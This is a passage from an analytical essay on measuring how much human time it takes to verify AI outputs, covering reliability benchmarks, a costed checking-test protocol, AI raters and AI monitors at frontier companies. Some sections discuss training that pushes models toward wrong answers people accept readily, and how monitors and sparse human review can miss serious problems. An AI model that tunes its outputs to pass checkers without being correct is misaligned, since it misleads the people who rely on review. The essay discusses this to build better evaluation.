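The plain set-up gave the reviewer no reason to skip one item rather than another, so all its output needed review. Hindsight understated the review burden by a factor of 2.7 for this set-up, but by only 1.2 for the set-up with citations and confidence. The hindsight figure should be a minimum, yet for the self-checking set-up it is higher than the figure from the level set in advance. This is probably because that level let too many errors through in four configurations, so the apparent gain over the set-up with citations and confidence is doubtful. The self-check also made the model take 2.3 times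 as long as the plain set-up.

The fall from 100% to 49% somewhat exaggerates the value of the ratings. The plain set-up was wrong on 3.8% of items, so a reviewer who checked a random 74% of items and found every error would leave about 1% wrong on average. Some configurations would then exceed the limit, which the ratings are meant to prevent. The quality of the ratings also varied by task. When the models summarised real fund documents, their confidence separated right from wrong claims with an average AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

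Ahuja's results also show that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 got every item right on one run of one case. Only 32 also met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all runs, the same answer each time, quotes that appear in the source and informative confidence ratings, where these applied.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, built a benchmark around the same idea at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The user names a reliability target, and the benchmark looks for the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach it. The test covered 16 systems and 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict with a confidence rating.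 People would review the verdicts below a chosen level of confidence, and the rest would go through unchecked. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share that goes through unchecked, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues chose the level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for R reached the target, which was 76%.

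| System | Accuracy without review | Share to review | Lowest h at which it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Does not qualify |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence ratings were worse at picking out its errors. GLM-5.2 looked best on the first half of the cases but missed the target on the second half. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and none of them allowed less than full review. Comparing models at a single target is unreliable when there are such gaps between values. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and better ratings, but it needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3,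 because the nearest available level gave it far more reliability than the target required.

No reviewer examined any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, so no arrangement could exceed 90% reliability, and at a target of 85% every system needed people to review more than nine cases in ten. They also didn't record how long checking took. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes for each of Sonnet 5's doubtful cases and 12 for each of GPT-5.4's, GPT-5.4 would take less reviewer time, averaging 4.7 minutes per case compared with 5.9. Having real reviewers check the cases and timing them would make this benchmark a measure of verification cost.

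### Rules for reporting a result

Lijo offers a ten-item checklist for claims that AI saves time, and several items apply equally to checking. One is a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI, since auditors who knew which work used AI might examine it more closely. Even blind auditors miss errors, but if they miss the same share in both groups, this shrinks the measured difference and doesn't create a false one.

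Verification should be timed with a clock, because people misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's study did. People's confidence is also a poor substitute for counting errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults, so they felt confident while missing defects that raised no alarm.

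A report should also state which average it uses. Suppose one task takes 10 minutes without AI and 20 with it, and another takes 100 minutes without AI and 50 with it. The time ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, which would mean that AI makes people 25% slower, and their geometric mean is 1, which would mean that it has no effect. Total time falls from 110 minutes to 70, a saving of 36%. Lijo recommends total time because managers want to know how many hours they save.

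A claim that people can skip review needs 3/q clean audits in a row, the number Lijo proposes, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. In Lijo's test of AI checkers, 140 clean drafts put the drafter's error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking became worthwhile at an error rate of 4.5%, which about 67 clean drafts are enough to rule out, so the review could have stopped. If one audit finds an error, the number of audits needed rises to roughly 4.7/q. The count also has to start again for a new model or a different kind of task.

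Developers should not use the same data to pick out the "reliable" tasks and to measure reliability on them. Lijo simulated 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, on which a model had an 80% chance of being right on every attempt. By luck, 38% of the tasks had at least nine successes, and the model's measured reliability on those was 93%. Using half of the attempts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure reliability removes this error.

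### A test protocol

The steps below describe a test of two systems that are each wrong about 5% of the time. The quantities and times are illustrative, and the pay rate is the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial.

1. **Tasks.** Draw 400 tasks at random from records of real work and publish the rules for including them. Real tasks contain private information, which takes perhaps 15 minutes per task to remove. Report how long the outputs are, because Bańka and Chudziak's model implies that a fixed amount of checking proves less about a long document. Keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

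2. **Natural errors.** Have both systems attempt every task, and have auditors examine every output without knowing which system wrote it. This should yield about 20 wrong outputs per system. At 30 minutes per output it is the most expensive step, and it gets worse as systems improve, since a system that is wrong 1% of the time would need 2,000 audits to yield the same 20. The auditors' verdicts can be wrong as well. Ahuja found one faulty answer key that had marked two models wrong for correct answers and made a third look perfect. Every automatic check had passed, and Ahuja noticed the fault only because the result looked implausible.

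3. **Seeded errors.** Plant errors in another 20 outputs per system to get enough wrong outputs for the test. The kind of error matters a great deal. Lijo's AI checker caught 89% of the errors in which a figure from another company had replaced the right one, which leaves a duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Copy the kinds that occur naturally, and report the results for natural and seeded errors separately.

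4. **Checkers.** Recruit 40 people who do this work for a living and record their experience. Each judges ten outputs from each system, half of them wrong, and never sees the same task twice. Specialists are scarce and expensive. Adding a group of novices would show whether the ranking depends on expertise, but would double the number of verdicts.

5. **Time.** Set a generous limit, such as 30 minutes, and ask for a provisional verdict after three. This gives two points on the curve of errors found against time for almost no extra expense, although an early verdict may bias the final one. Record a checker who runs out of time as undecided, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, who counted this as a rejection.

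6. **Stakes.** Pay a bonus for correct verdicts and deduct more for a missed error than for a false alarm, in proportion to the harm each would do at work. No bonus matches the prospect of a client finding the mistake. Checkers who see that half of the outputs are wrong will also become more suspicious than they would be in their jobs. A second round with one wrong output in ten would test for this, but 100 verdicts on wrong outputs per system would take 2,000 verdicts in all, or about $50,000.

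7. **Interface.** Show each output as the product shows it, with its links, tests and explanations, and let checkers use their normal tools. Log which sources they open, as Zhou and colleagues logged clicks. If the product includes an AI checker, test the same people with and without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* measures the AI checker's contribution as the increase in the square of d′, the signal detection measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which would also show how often they simply adopt it.

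8. **Scoring.** Count an error as caught only if the checker points to it, as Zhou and colleagues did. Publish the mean and median time, the share of errors missed, the share of right outputs rejected, and the escaped errors per hundred tasks at the natural error rate. Calculate the uncertainty by checker, not by verdict. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, intervals that ignored differences between workers contained the true value 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

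The 40 checkers give 200 verdicts on wrong outputs for each system. If the verdicts were independent, about 160 per system would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 55%. But verdicts from the same person are correlated, as are verdicts on the same output, so 200 leaves only a small margin.

| Work | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 400 tasks | 100 | $15,000 |
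| Auditing 800 outputs | 400 | $60,000 |
| Planting 40 errors | 20 | $3,000 |
| 800 verdicts at 10 minutes each | 133 | $20,000 |
| Total | 653 | $98,000 |

Auditing takes three times as many hours as the checking it is used to score. The tasks could be reused for a third system, but the new audits and verdicts would cost another $41,500. AI judges could pick out suspicious outputs for the auditors, but the test would then contain only errors that AI judges can find, which may also be the easiest for people to find.

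### AI raters as a substitute

Developers could score far more outputs if AI models stood in for the checkers, as small verifiers do in training. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a score, which measures whether a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The method sorts answers into four groups by whether they are right and whether a rater judged them correctly before seeing the justification. The score is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged equally over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90% but a score of only 50%.

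The study compared three AI raters with 19 students on 40 competition-level maths problems. The AI raters' agreement with the students was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Justifications raised the AI raters' accuracy from 55% to 85% when the raters could not reason before answering, but the students' accuracy was 84% without justifications and 81% with them. The students could probably solve many of the problems themselves. The score also does not include time, so AI raters could screen models between human tests but could not replace those tests.

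### Outputs that only look easy to check

The main objection to any such measure is that developers would train models to score well on it by producing text that people approve quickly, whether or not it is correct. Zhu and colleagues found signs that ordinary training already pushes models in this direction. They examined wrong answers that AI raters had accepted before seeing a justification. With the justification, the raters recognised 72% of such errors that one small model made before it was trained on human preferences, and 60% of those it made afterwards. Across seven models, the more accurate ones also tended to have lower scores, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise.

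Counting missed errors as well as time deals with most of this problem, provided the errors are counted per task and not as a share of all errors. Suppose a system gets 4% of its outputs wrong and checkers catch half of these errors, so 2% of outputs contain a missed error. If the developer made the system add blatant mistakes to another 4% of outputs, and checkers caught all of them, the share of errors caught would rise from 50% to 75%. Checkers would still miss the errors in 2% of outputs, and people would have more work to redo. Published results should therefore lead with missed errors per hundred tasks and total human time, including repairs.

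Fresh tasks and natural errors make it harder to train for the test. They don't help if a model's errors are subtle enough to fool the auditors, who are human too, though they have more time. Users would later find some of those errors, so the organisation that runs the test should revise its old results as corrections come in.

### Differences between checkers

In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), 12 people chose between pairs of AI responses for use in education. The median time per choice was 21 seconds for the fastest participant and 137 seconds for the slowest. Finding errors is a different task, but speed probably varies as much there. If a test assigned one system to fast checkers and another to slow ones, the difference in checking times would mostly reflect the checkers' speed.

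Having the same people judge both systems removes much of this variation from the comparison, but the measured times still apply only to people like those in the test. Even the ranking can depend on the checker, for example if one system's explanations help novices but slow down experts. The evaluator should then publish a separate ranking for each group. Separate rankings are harder to advertise but more useful to a buyer who knows which group their staff belong to.

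### If AI does the checking

AI already does much of the checking, as agent-only code reviews on GitHub show, and the leading AI companies have gone furthest. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand transcripts, of which people review about 50. OpenAI's reporting implies that its systems escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. If this spreads to other work, human checking time per output will fall close to zero, and measuring it may seem pointless.

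The total time may be small, but each human minute then has to cover far more work. Suppose one in a hundred of the flagged transcripts showed a serious problem. That would be 1,000 a week, and reviewing 50 random transcripts a week would find one about every two weeks. Staff presumably do better by picking the most worrying cases, but measuring how much better requires auditing the ones they left out. Unflagged transcripts also need audits, to find errors the monitors miss. By the 3/q rule, showing that serious problems occur in fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged transcripts would take about 30,000 audits that find none.

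*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a reviewer or company with a duty to review can't meet that duty by pointing to an AI system. It describes the limit on accountable review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need it, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. At 15 minutes each, a team that receives 1,000 outputs a week needs 250 hours of review. If it has only 100 hours, it can skim everything, review 400 outputs properly, or use an AI checker to choose the 400. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence about skimming from patent offices, where examiners who got less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less often valid.

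AI checkers will make human checking time irrelevant for some kinds of work. Where audits show that the error rate of the work these checkers approve is below the acceptable limit, people can stop checking, and a standard test should report a checking time of zero. The total should still include the human time spent on audits.

### Measuring only the whole job

For an organisation that can afford one, a whole-job trial is a better guide to whether to buy a system than a checking test, because it directly measures the time and errors that matter to a buyer. A checking test could favour a system that is easy to check but slow to use, as D is in the invented workload.

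The trials are too expensive to repeat for every model. Detecting a 10% change in developers' time would take about $400,000 in pay, four times the total cost of the checking test above. A checking test also avoids the refusals that hampered METR's follow-up trial, because nobody has to give up AI. It shows AI developers what to fix, whereas a whole job could be slow because of poor drafts, long waits or errors that are hard to find.

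A whole-job trial also stops the clock when the work changes hands, so it leaves out any checking that later readers do.

An evaluator could run the checking test and the trials on the same few systems and see whether the test predicts the trial results. If it did, the test could cover the many models that will never go through a trial. If it didn't, evaluators would have to find out which part of the job the test left out before anyone used its scores to choose between systems.
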